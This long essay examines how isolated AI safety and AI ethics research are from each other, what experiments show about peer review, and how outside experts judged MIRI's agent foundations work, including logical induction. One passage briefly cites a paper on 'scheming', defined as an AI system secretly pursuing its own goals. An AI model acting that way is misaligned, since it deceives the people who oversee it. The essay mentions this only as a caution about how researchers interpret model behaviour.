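Researchers have measured the separation between AI safety and AI ethics. AI ethics deals mainly with harms that AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions, while AI safety deals more with keeping advanced systems reliable and under control. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keyword lists followed by a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. Most of their network analysis covers the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers.

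They report that 83.1% of ties between authors stay within one of the two groups. Of the ties that involve a safety researcher, 73.5% are with another safety researcher. Of those that involve an ethics researcher, 68.2% are with another ethics researcher. These percentages are consistent with 469 of every 1,000 ties joining two safety researchers, 362 joining two ethics researchers and 169 crossing between the groups. On the external-internal index, safety scores −0.47 and ethics −0.36.

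Because the two groups are of similar size, random matching would put about half of the ties within a group. The 83% figure is less striking against that baseline, but the gap is still wide.

Part of that gap comes from the way Roytburg and Miller labelled authors. They scored each paper by its keywords and each author by their papers, so writing a safety paper together moves both authors towards the safety label. An author with only safety papers can never have a tie to an author with only ethics papers, because their joint paper would have to be purely about safety and purely about ethics. Roytburg and Miller compared their results with networks in which they had shuffled the labels or rewired the ties, but neither comparison removes this effect. A fairer test would leave out the paper that creates a tie when labelling the two authors. A sharp division into two camps also fits poorly with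 the 51% of the 4,564 authors who had used keywords from both lists.

Roytburg and Miller also conclude that the connection between the camps depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two groups, and the best-connected 5% lie on 88.1%. When the group labels are shuffled, the figures are 52.9% and 86.4%, so most of this concentration would exist in any network where a few people write with many others. (The paper's abstract attributes more than 85% of the connections to 5% of papers, but the results are for authors.) A more telling finding is that a chain of at most five ties connects 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random.

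People can study the same problems without working together. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,780 safety papers and 1,770 ethics papers. The two sets differed clearly in emphasis but overlapped considerably on transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. They warn that groups that share venues but avoid each other's questions may rediscover each other's concepts without citing them.

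Neither study isolates theoretical alignment research. Roytburg and Miller included only conference papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out blog posts because they usually lack useful metadata, but much of the theory appears in them. AI ethics researchers are also not the most important outsiders for checking a theorem about logical uncertainty. A more useful study would count citations from alignment theory to mathematical logic, decision theory and theoretical computer science, and separately count citations in the other direction. Alignment theorists may often cite logicians while few logicians cite them, and a count of joint papers would miss that.

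### What critics and insiders say about the separation

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues give the fullest critical account of the AI safety community in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). The community has roots in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and in longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. They examined the community's web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, published safety research, and prize competitions.

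They argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. They illustrate this with an imaginary student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job at a technology company and reads safety papers on the same forums in the evening. The people who recruited this student also supply the research and the discussion of it. A prize can work similarly, since whoever offers it usually decides which question is worth answering and what counts as a good answer.

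The FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried financed until his exchange collapsed in 2022, paid some computer science professors to teach less and do safety research. In the podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Ahmed argued that some of them took this as an ordinary grant and did not ask what the funder believed. Ahmed also kept meeting people who said they disagreed with some of the ideas but liked the community. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue in which the study appeared, added that related non-profits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in the US Congress, and argued that this crowds out other views.

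The grants to professors can also support the opposite conclusion. A funder who pays outsiders to work on a problem makes the field less insular, at least if the professors remain free to say that the research is misguided. Checking whether they were free to do so would require comparing what they published before and after the grant. The editors of the journal issue also brought together papers that had struggled to get published elsewhere, and the contributors reviewed one another's work. This is a version of the practice that Ahmed and colleagues criticise, though it doesn't make their criticism wrong.

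People who work on AI safety give more ordinary reasons for keeping to themselves. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* criticises the field and discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also funds much of the research. Alex Altair, who had recently been choosing applicants for the agent foundations group Dovetail, told the magazine that it is "just so much easier" to take on someone he already knows, because a stranger has to be vetted first. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time at the frontier of AI. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that someone who expects human-level AI within two years might see writing papers as a waste of time.

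The argument from speed is stronger for experiments than for theory, because a test of one company's latest model may be out of date in three months, while a theorem about agents will still be true. Researchers also cite access to secret models as a reason for working inside companies, but theorists don't need that access. If advanced AI is two years away, a theorist may still have better things to do than spend six months revising a paper, but an outsider could check the proof while the author worked on the next one.

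Outsiders have also avoided alignment research. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics regarded alignment as very fringe. Naomi Saphra of Harvard compared their suspicion to what people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Counts of co-authored papers cannot show whether the field or the outsiders are refusing to collaborate.

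In a 2023 forum post, Krueger listed three reasons that safety researchers outside universities had given him for not publishing in the usual machine learning venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. The first reason is the most worrying, because people who have never met a good critic from another field can't know what criticism they are missing.

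Interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) suggest that the AI safety field is more divided than outsiders tend to assume. The interviewer asked what AI will do and what safety research should achieve, not how open the field is. Still, if the respondents disagreed about basic questions, a shared social circle had not made them all think alike.

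### Whether the separation made the work worse

The network studies show that researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mostly coauthor papers with others in their own field. The interviews suggest that this is due to mistrust, convenience, time pressure and funding from a few sources. Neither the studies nor the interviews show that this insularity makes the research worse.

The nearest thing to evidence of harm is a complaint about wasted effort. According to Transformer, language-processing researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal workings, ignore academic venues and reinvent existing methods. Someone could check this by listing the reinvented methods and the dates of the originals. A reinvented method may still work well, in which case the loss is the months spent developing it.

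Transformer also quotes a paper on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. The paper compares this research with attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language, and warns that a tight-knit group of authors who already expect dangerous AI may read too much into what a model does. The warning is reasonable, but showing that this has happened would require examples of claims that insiders accepted and later tests refuted, and the rate at which this happens in more open fields.

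For theoretical work, researchers could test directly whether outside contact reduces errors. They could take 100 proofs from alignment papers and forum posts, half by authors who have collaborated with outside mathematicians and half by authors who haven't, and pay mathematicians to check them without knowing who wrote which. If 10 proofs in the first half had serious errors and 20 in the second, that would suggest that outside contact helps. But better mathematicians may find it easier to attract outside collaborators, so the test would have to compare authors with similar training.

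### The case for temporary isolation

Some separation may help a young field. One argument is that it keeps several approaches alive. Suppose an approach would eventually succeed, but a first attempt at it has a 40% chance of failing. If one group tries it and everyone else follows the result, the whole field has a 40% chance of giving up. If three groups try it independently, without hearing about one another's results, the chance that all three give up is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%.

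This argument supports separation between groups within a field, not between the field and everyone else. If alignment theorists all read the same forum and apply to the same funder, they will all hear about an early disappointment, however few outsiders they know. A field that is closed to outsiders and closely connected inside therefore gets little of this benefit. Independent groups in different universities would get more.

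Another argument is that outsiders will judge a new idea by the standards of an older subject. Physicists judged Maxwell's theory of light this way. Someone who had to satisfy them first might have given up, or spent years modelling the ether, a medium that doesn't exist.

Cheng and colleagues provide some indirect support for waiting. In an idea's first seven years, a one-standard-deviation drop in the share of past collaborators among its authors is associated with only about one more article a year. After more than twenty years, it is associated with over 15 more. Their coefficients imply that the percentage gain also grows, from about 10% in the fourth year to more than 100% in the twenty-second, so the difference isn't just because older ideas appear in more articles. (The late figure is somewhat too high, because one standard deviation below the average share would be less than zero.)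 A wide circle of authors therefore seems to matter little at first, at least for an idea's popularity. These data can't show whether outsiders would have caught mistakes in those early years.

Fields tend to stay isolated after the original reasons for it are gone. Researchers who have never written for outsiders don't learn how, which was one of the excuses Krueger heard, and starting gets harder each year. Students then learn the field's vocabulary from its own members and may not notice which of its assumptions would surprise a logician or an economist. Cold fusion researchers published for years without ever forming a connected field, so time alone doesn't bring a group out of isolation.

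The history of game theory suggests a more limited kind of protection. Princeton's mathematicians let their students work for years on problems that most economists thought useless, but they never excused anyone from having a proof checked. Alignment theorists could likewise ask outside mathematicians to check their theorems from the start, while postponing the argument about whether the theorems matter. They could also decide in advance when to have that argument, for example once two independent groups have adopted the same definition, or after three years if that hasn't happened.

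## Experiments on how well expert review works

Having outside mathematicians check a theorem helps only if expert reviewers usually find mistakes, and asking people whether the theorem matters helps only if the answer depends on more than who is asked. Researchers have tested both conditions, mostly in machine learning and medicine. A small field also has to weigh judges who know the work but are often the author's collaborators or rivals against judges who have no stake in it.

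### Two committees judging the same papers

In 2014 and again in 2021, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference, had two independent committees review the same random tenth of that year's submissions. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, analyse it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report on the 2021 experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

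| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Rate of disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Rate expected by chance | about 38% | 35.1% |

The chance figure comes from the committees' average acceptance rate for these papers, which was 22.7% in 2021. If each committee had accepted 22.7% of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%, of them. The real committees' disagreement rate was about a third lower.

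The same data are less encouraging about how much an acceptance means. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. With a lottery, that share would have been 77% in 2021. Rejections were more consistent, since the other committee would have accepted only 15% of the papers that one committee rejected.

The two committees would have agreed less if NeurIPS had been more selective in 2021. If it had accepted only the papers recommended for a talk or a special mention, one committee would have chosen 29 and the other 25, with three in common. That overlap is barely better than chance, so a young field that uses prizes to mark its best work should expect the choice of winners to depend heavily on the judges.

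The 2021 figures have two flaws, which probably bias the rate of disagreement in opposite directions. Authors saw both sets of reviews, and some argued their case only to the committee that seemed friendlier, which may have made the committees disagree more often. The 580 papers that neither committee accepted include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. Excluding those raises the rate of disagreement to 26.6%.

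Cortes and Lawrence also estimated where the disagreement comes from. They split each reviewer's score into three parts: a quality that all reviewers of the paper perceive, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. After removing leniency, they found that the shared part and the personal part each accounted for about half of the variation in scores.

More reviewers would help up to a point. Aczel, Barwich and colleagues (2025), in *The present and future of peer review*, cite an analysis of 45 studies in which the average correlation between two reviewers of the same manuscript was 0.34. If two reviewers' scores have correlation r, the average scores of two separate panels of k reviewers should have correlation

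kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.34, that gives 0.61 for panels of three and 0.76 for panels of six. The 2021 committees, which usually had at least three reviewers per paper, reached 0.59.

But averaging can't remove an opinion that all the reviewers share. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that both accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly and still be wrong. If everyone qualified to review for a small field learned the subject from the same few people, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

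### Disagreements about errors and about importance

After the 2021 decisions, the organisers showed senior reviewers what the other committee had written about the 203 disputed papers, and received comments on 99 of them. The reviewer called the paper borderline in 48% of the answers, stood by their own committee's decision in 45%, and thought the other committee had been right in 7%.

Some disputes were about the value of the contribution. In others, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work. Four papers that one committee had accepted had a fatal flaw, so the organisers rejected them. The committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal in only two more cases.

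The 2014 reviewers were required to score each paper's overall quality from 1 to 10 and, separately, to mark whether it could have a major impact or was unlikely to have much. The two committees' quality scores had a correlation of 0.55, but their impact scores had a correlation of only 0.27. The gap may be partly because a score with two values carries less information than one with ten.

Neither score predicted later citations well. Among the 414 accepted papers, Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between quality scores and citations seven years later (0.05), and a weak one for impact scores (0.16). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation for quality scores was slightly higher, at 0.22. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. That may be too harsh, because accepted papers all have fairly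 high scores, and a narrow range of scores lowers any correlation. Citations also measure popularity, not only merit. Still, one rejected paper was later cited more than all but two of the accepted ones.

More expertise might not stop reviewers from disagreeing. Few people know a paper better than its co-authors, but in a survey at NeurIPS 2021, co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about which of two was better roughly a third of the time. Random rankings would have disagreed half the time.

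### Informed judges and independent judges

The economist Danielle Li (2013) measured how a reviewer's closeness to a subject affects their judgement. Her paper *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, a draft of a later article, uses 93,558 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Committees of active scientists score the applications, and the NIH funds them almost entirely in order of score.

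Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Comparing applicants who had close reviewers with those who didn't would be misleading, because good scientists are cited more and also tend to write better applications. Li avoided this problem by using the fact that permanent members of NIH committees have more influence than temporary members. Permanent members serve for four years and usually give the first assessment of eight to ten applications at a meeting, while temporary members assess one or two.

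Li compared grant applicants whose work exactly one committee member had cited. For some applicants that member was permanent, and for others temporary. Li found that the two groups had nearly identical records and that their applications were about equally good. If applicants cited by a permanent member win more grants, the likely reason is that the reviewer who knew their work had more say.

To separate expertise from bias, Li also needed to know how good each application was, including the rejected ones. NIH applicants often propose research they have nearly finished. Li therefore looked for articles by the applicant on the same topic that appeared within a year of the meeting, too soon for the grant to have paid for them, and counted how often other scientists later cited them. Bias would lead a committee to favour close applicants however good their work was, while expertise would make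 its decisions follow quality more closely.

Li found that committees were biased toward applicants whose research area was close to a permanent member's, but also judged the quality of their work better. Bias added about 0.5 percentage points to an applicant's chance of funding for each close permanent member, equivalent to about 73 citations, when the average chance was 21.4%. An extra 100 citations' worth of quality added 0.67 points for an applicant with no close permanent member and 1.09 points for an applicant with one, so the committee was over 60% more responsive to quality in the second case. A reviewer who knew the area could therefore reduce a weak applicant's chance of funding.

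The benefit was slightly larger than the harm. Had committees treated close applicants like everyone else, the funded research would have earned 2–3% fewer citations. In the published article, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Li writes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. According to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li also warned that a clubby field may discourage newcomers from entering, which a count of citations to funded work would not measure.

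Li's result is weaker evidence for using insiders as reviewers in a small field than at the NIH. The NIH bars an applicant's co-authors, advisers and colleagues from taking part in the review, so Li measured only the milder kinds of closeness that remain. Biomedical citations also come from thousands of laboratories, whereas in a field of a hundred people, many of the citations come from the reviewers themselves. If they overrate a fashionable topic, they will also cite it, and those citations will make their biased reviews look accurate.

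Personal connections seem to affect even judgements of whether finished work is sound. In *The sociology of scientific validity*, Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018) studied reviews of neuroscience manuscripts and found that professional connections between authors and reviewers were associated with biased judgements. The reviewers weren't assigned at random, so favouritism isn't the only possible explanation. People who work in the same circles also tend to share views about which methods are valid, so a reviewer may sincerely approve of a method that an outsider would question.

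### Closeness and novelty in a randomised experiment

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, assigned reviewers to grant proposals at random. A US medical school was offering the grants for research on endocrine disease, and 142 of its researchers each scored 15 of the 150 proposals from 1 to 10, which produced 2,130 scores. The reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

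The researchers measured closeness by comparing the standard medical keywords for a proposal with those for the evaluator's publications. The closest evaluators scored proposals about one point lower than the most distant ones did, the opposite of the favouritism in Li's study. Boudreau and colleagues think experts notice more faults. They calculate that using only the closest evaluators would have moved the average proposal by more than 30 places in the ranking.

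The two studies may be compatible. The NIH reviewers knew whose application they were reading, and a grant could bring money and attention to their own area, while the medical school's evaluators saw no names. Perhaps experts are strict about the details of a subject they know but generous to people whose work they already use. Neither study tested this, but if it is true, small fields would struggle to prevent that generosity by hiding names, because a reviewer can often guess the author from the topic and the notation.

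Novel proposals also scored badly. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* defines novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, an index of medical research. If 22 of the 66 pairs in a 12-keyword proposal are new, the share is one-third. The most novel proposal would be expected to score 2.67 points lower than the least novel one, if they were otherwise alike. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of this difference. Among conventional proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

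This is weaker evidence than the result on closeness. It comes from 689 of the scores, and researchers can't randomly vary a proposal's novelty while keeping everything else the same. Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that highly novel projects might really be worse bets on average. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely only on outsiders to judge the importance of pre-paradigmatic work, much of which will look strange to them.

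### How many errors reviewers find

Experimenters can measure how well reviewers find errors by planting some in a manuscript. *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, by Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues, describes a 1998 medical study in which Fiona Godlee and colleagues gave reviewers a paper with eight deliberate weaknesses in its design and analysis. The average reviewer found two. Only 10% found four or more, and 16% found none. In a later study, reviewers caught less than a third of the major errors, and training them made only a small difference that did not last six months.

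If three reviewers each had an independent one-in-four chance of noticing a particular flaw, at least one would notice it 58% of the time. In practice the figure is probably lower, since a flaw that is hard for one reviewer to see is usually hard for the others.

A gap in a proof is more definite than a weakness in a medical trial, so mathematicians may do better than medical reviewers, but only if they read the proof. The 2021 NeurIPS review form let reviewers say they were "fairly confident" in their assessment while stating that they had not carefully checked the mathematics. An editor of a theoretical journal could ask each reviewer which proofs they checked.

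### AI assistance

In 2025, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large machine learning conference, ran an experiment in which an AI system gave feedback on randomly selected reviews to the people who had written them. Porsdam Mann and colleagues report that the reviews revised in response became longer, and that raters who did not know which version was which judged the revised versions better. This is good evidence that AI can help reviewers write more useful reviews, but not that the reviewers found more errors or that the conference accepted better papers.

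Direct tests of how well language models find errors in papers have been small and are quickly outdated. In 2023, two researchers put mathematical and conceptual mistakes into 13 short computer science papers, and GPT-4 found the mistake in seven. GPT-4 is now several generations old. Porsdam Mann and colleagues note that one of its successors solved 74% of a set of olympiad-level problems, compared with 12% for a version of GPT-4. Current models are far better still, so the 2023 result is best read as a minimum for what models can do now.

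Another study compared GPT-4's comments on papers with those of human reviewers. For submissions to *Nature* journals, 31% of GPT-4's points overlapped with those of an individual reviewer, compared with 29% between two human reviewers. Both rates are low, so their similarity doesn't show that either GPT-4 or the reviewers were right.

Two papers from 2026 warn against using AI review tools to decide what is important. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, accepts that AI is well suited to checking for plagiarism, fake citations and results that don't follow from a paper's own data. Passing those checks is necessary for a good paper but doesn't show that a paper is good. Hullman objects when developers also rank papers by signs of quality that a machine can detect, because researchers still dispute what those signs mean and authors will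 learn to produce them.

Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, gives an example of how a tool's purpose can change. In 2020 a group trained a model on 96 psychology studies to predict whether other researchers had succeeded in replicating a study, and its accuracy in later tests was between 65% and 78%. The researchers who repeated the studies judged 39% of the replications successful, but when they pooled the old and new data, 68% of the original effects still held up. A prediction of whether a replication will be judged successful is a poor guide to whether the effect will hold up in the pooled data, yet the model's developers recommended it for judging how much confidence to have in a finding.

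Hullman and Lee make arguments without testing them in trials, and both write mainly about empirical research. Their point easily extends to theory, where an editor shouldn't record an AI system's verification of a proof as a high score for the whole paper.

### Open, paid, blinded and structured review

Aczel and colleagues discuss most of the proposed reforms to peer review. Their article is a perspective, not a systematic survey, but it draws on several systematic reviews of randomised trials. The largest review covered 24 trials and found that changing what reviewers do improved the quality of reviewing only slightly.

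| Practice | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing or signing reviews | In trials, open review markedly lowered the rejection rate | Reviewers may go easy on powerful authors |
| Paying reviewers | Mostly argument so far | Token payments may not change behaviour, and few journals can afford more |
| Hiding authors' names | Reduces the advantage of famous authors and institutions, and perhaps some gender bias | Often hard to achieve |
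| Checklists | Reminding medical reviewers to use them had no effect in trials | May work better for sharing code and data |
| Having editors rank objections by how serious they are | None yet | Needs skilled editors with time to spare |
| Adding a statistician | The largest improvement in manuscripts in a review of 22 trials | Good statisticians are scarce |

These findings suggest that a better form is unlikely to fix peer review. The most successful change was adding a reviewer who could check something the others could not. In a theoretical field, the natural counterpart is a mathematician who checks only the proofs. The evidence is less useful for judging the Alignment Journal's decision to pay its reviewers, because nobody seems to have shown how much a substantial payment improves a review.

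### Applying this to a small theoretical field

Most of these studies concern large empirical fields with thousands of possible reviewers, so their findings may not apply to a field of a few dozen theorists. It still seems reasonable to use mixed panels, score correctness and importance separately, and publish reviewers' reasons.

A small field can't simply exclude every reviewer with an interest. Suppose it has 40 competent reviewers, including the three authors of a paper, and each author has worked with eight of the others, with no overlap. Barring the authors and their collaborators leaves 13. Li's study suggests that the excluded reviewers might have been the best informed, and the work of Teplitskiy and colleagues suggests that a panel of only those reviewers would be too kind. A mixed panel could include one insider, one mathematician from elsewhere, and one researcher from a neighbouring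 subject such as decision theory. Agent foundations has had little review by outsiders of this kind, apart from the reports that Open Philanthropy commissioned.

Members of a review panel should write down their scores before they see one another's. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* describes experiments in which 369 evaluators from seven universities scored 97 projects and could change their scores after seeing other people's. Evaluators lowered their scores after seeing more critical ones by more than they raised them after seeing more favourable ones. One sceptical outsider who speaks first could therefore lead a panel to reject an unusual paper.

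Cortes and Lawrence recommend separate scores for clarity, rigour, significance and originality, because reviewers who give a single number may each weight these differently. Two reviewers might both give a paper 6 out of 10, one because the theorem is correct but trivial, and the other because it is important but has a gap in its proof. An editor who saw only the average wouldn't know about the gap. With separate scores, the editor can insist on settling whether the proof is right before publication, without waiting for everyone to agree that the theorem matters. NeurIPS reviewers and even co-authors often disagree about that.

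Publishing the reviewers' reasons lets readers judge importance for themselves. For example, readers can discount a reviewer's praise for a theorem if they learn that the reviewer liked it because it extends the reviewer's own framework. But publication may also make reviews gentler, if the lower rejection rate under open review is a sign of reluctance to criticise. Leaving out the reviewers' names would help only a little in a field where everyone recognises everyone else's style.

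A small journal could not easily find out whether these practices make its decisions more consistent. Even with 166 papers, the 2014 NeurIPS experiment only narrowed the share of accepted papers that a second committee would also accept to between about 38% and 64%. A journal that received 30 papers a year and sent each to two panels would need more than five years to collect as many. Its editors could more easily test how well reviewers catch errors by inserting a known gap into each of ten old proofs, with the authors' permission, and counting how many the reviewers find.

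## What outside experts made of agent foundations research

In 2016 Open Philanthropy assembled something like a mixed panel to judge research by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had asked for support. Open Philanthropy had found MIRI's work especially hard to assess because it often belonged to no academic subfield and few people were clearly qualified to evaluate it. The reviews, and a later dispute among philosophers about decision theory, show in unusual detail what outsiders thought of agent foundations research.

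### The 2016 review

MIRI sent five results from the previous 18 months that it considered noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, to learn what an additional researcher might contribute. Four of the results were about how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has had time to prove. The other was about how a system can reason about systems like itself. Three were finished papers and one was a draft. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth, logical induction, and wanted to keep it confidential.

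Four technical advisers (Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt) shared the four written works, two to each. Open Philanthropy also commissioned anonymous reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The two groups had different jobs. According to an email that Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, reproduces, the outside reviewers would judge the arguments, their novelty and difficulty, and whether they improved anyone's understanding of reasoning with limited computing power. Only the advisers would judge whether the work made advanced AI safer. (Nate Soares was MIRI's executive director.)

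Open Philanthropy published the reviews of the finished papers in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). The best-received paper, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, concerns a program that replaces itself with a new version only after proving that the new version is trustworthy. Gödel showed that no consistent logical system that includes basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so the program can't simply prove that a successor using the same logic is trustworthy. Fallenstein and Kumar start from extra assumptions about very large infinite sets, and each update uses up one assumption. A program that starts with five can approve a successor that works with four, and so on. They implemented the idea in proof-checking software.

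The outside reviewer thought about 20 people in the world could have started such a project immediately, and called the paper exceptionally well written. The reviewer's main reservation was that nobody had yet tried the method on a real self-updating program. One of the advisers thought the paper was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but was "really unexcited" about it as safety research because they expected AI systems to rely on rules of thumb rather than proofs.

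"Inductive Coherence", by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, did less well. It gives a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, so that the probabilities improve with time and respect the logical relations between the statements. One outside reviewer thought the theorems were correct and clearly written but didn't see why these were the right properties to want. The reviewer also noted that the method's running time is doubly exponential. If it grew like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, going from n = 5 to n = 6 would raise the number of steps from about 4 billion to 18 billion billion. Soares replied that earlier ideals of inductive reasoning can't be computed at all, so a method that needs an absurd but finite time is progress.

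The most serious technical complaint concerned a paper on predicting the results of computations that take longer and longer to finish. One reviewer found several gaps in the proof of a lemma that the main theorem depends on, and concluded that the result was not established, though the proof could probably be repaired with considerable effort. Jessica Taylor, one of the paper's authors, wrote a note defending the disputed steps, and MIRI added the clarifications to the paper.

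The two outside reviewers of that paper also disagreed about seemingly factual questions. One thought any competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two, while the other thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, and perhaps another month or two to write a correct proof. One believed nobody else had studied unbounded delays, but the other listed nine earlier works on delayed feedback and said a 2013 theorem already covered some unbounded cases. Such disagreements matter more when a paper has only two reviewers, because a grant-maker could easily have heard from only one.

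Mathematics could settle another objection. A reviewer asked why the researchers hadn't used a standard method that combines several forecasters and gives more weight to those that have done well. Soares answered with an example from the paper. Suppose the outcomes come in batches of 10, 100 and 1,000, a single coin toss decides every outcome in a batch, and nobody sees the outcomes until the batch ends. If the third coin lands heads, a forecaster that always predicts heads has been right at least 1,000 times out of 1,110. The standard method will then give it almost all the weight, although the next coin is still fair.

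### The verdict and the grant

Open Philanthropy concluded that most of the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Its advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. They generally doubted that solving the problems on MIRI's agenda would be crucial for safety, and thought the work especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

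Open Philanthropy nevertheless recommended $500,000. It had considered about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. Its reasons for the grant included MIRI's early work in drawing attention to the alignment problem, the value of having people pursue unusual approaches, and the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. It also thought its own technical verdict might be wrong. In Laudan's terms, the grant is evidence that Open Philanthropy thought the research worth pursuing, but not that it accepted the results.

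In its public reply, MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and the criticisms reasonable, and said they mostly matched predictions Soares had made beforehand. MIRI had warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without long conversations, whether or not it had made real progress. If that is true, the negative reviews are only weak evidence against progress. For example, if such reviews were 80% likely if MIRI had made progress and 90% likely if it hadn't, someone who began 50% confident that it had should fall only to about 47%.

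But the predictions were not accurate enough to support this defence. Soares gave the paper by Fallenstein and Kumar only a 10% chance of a good outside review, and it got the best review. He also wrote that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result about delayed computations incorrect, but one reviewer nearly did. The reviewers could tell papers apart and praised one that had little to do with their usual subjects, which makes it harder to believe they would have been unimpressed by whatever MIRI sent.

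MIRI's better argument was that reviewers had seen two halves of one idea in separate papers. "Inductive Coherence" describes a method that respects logical relations, so that the probabilities of two contradictory statements never add up to more than 1. The paper on delayed computations describes a method that learns from patterns, such as how often a digit has appeared in π so far. Soares agreed that neither paper was compelling alone. The simple ways of respecting logical relations and learning from patterns conflicted, and the attempt to combine them led to logical induction. A reviewer who had only one of the papers was unlikely to see this connection.

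### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues' criterion for good reasoning about unproved statements works like a market:

1. Each day the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for tickets on mathematical statements. A ticket pays $1 if its statement is true, so the price is the reasoner's probability for it.
2. A separate process slowly proves statements, which rules out some combinations of true and false.
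3. A trader is a program that decides, within a reasonable computing time, which tickets to buy or sell at each day's prices.
4. A trader exploits the reasoner if its holdings could become worth any amount, however large, while its possible losses never exceed some fixed limit. The values that count are those that the proofs so far haven't ruled out.

The reasoner meets the criterion if no trader exploits it. Suppose it keeps pricing tickets at 30 cents when each pays $1 if some distant digit of π is 7. If a tenth of these digits are 7s, a trader who sells the tickets gains an average of 20 cents on each. The trader can keep making money at limited risk by keeping its bets small until earlier ones are settled. The reasoner must bring its prices down towards 10 cents long before anyone can calculate the digits, unless there is a pattern that some trader can find quickly.

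The ordinary Dutch book argument allows any set of bets, including ones that only a bookmaker who knew every theorem could find. Garrabrant and colleagues change this by asking only for protection against bookmakers who can work out their bets in a reasonable time.

The proof that such a reasoner exists combines all possible traders into one, limiting how much each can lose and giving most of them tiny stakes. Each day the algorithm searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. Because traders must change their orders smoothly as prices change, a fixed-point theorem, the kind of result Nash used for his equilibrium, guarantees that these prices exist.

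The logical induction criterion limits only what happens in the long run. A reasoner could set ridiculous prices for the first million days and still meet it. The advisers had raised this objection to "Inductive Coherence". One of them said they wanted to know whether a particular system with a fixed amount of computing was behaving reasonably. Logical induction is a much stronger result, but it doesn't answer that objection.

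In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years, which aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason was that a machine learning researcher, whom Open Philanthropy did not name, had reviewed logical induction and thought very highly of it. The researcher had an outstanding reputation in the field and was interested in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody comparable who was as excited about MIRI's work. It was also less worried by then that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement, because it had made other grants in the area.

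One expert's enthusiasm is decent evidence that a result is interesting, but its strength depends on how many other experts read the result. If ten experts each had a 10% chance of liking a mediocre result, there would be a 65% chance that at least one would like it. Open Philanthropy said that it wouldn't usually make such a grant because of a single review, and that it was still sceptical after considering its advisers' opinions together. But it valued the chance that unusual research might prove extremely important. Good Ventures, the foundation that funds many of Open Philanthropy's recommendations, lists a further $2,652,500 for MIRI over two years.

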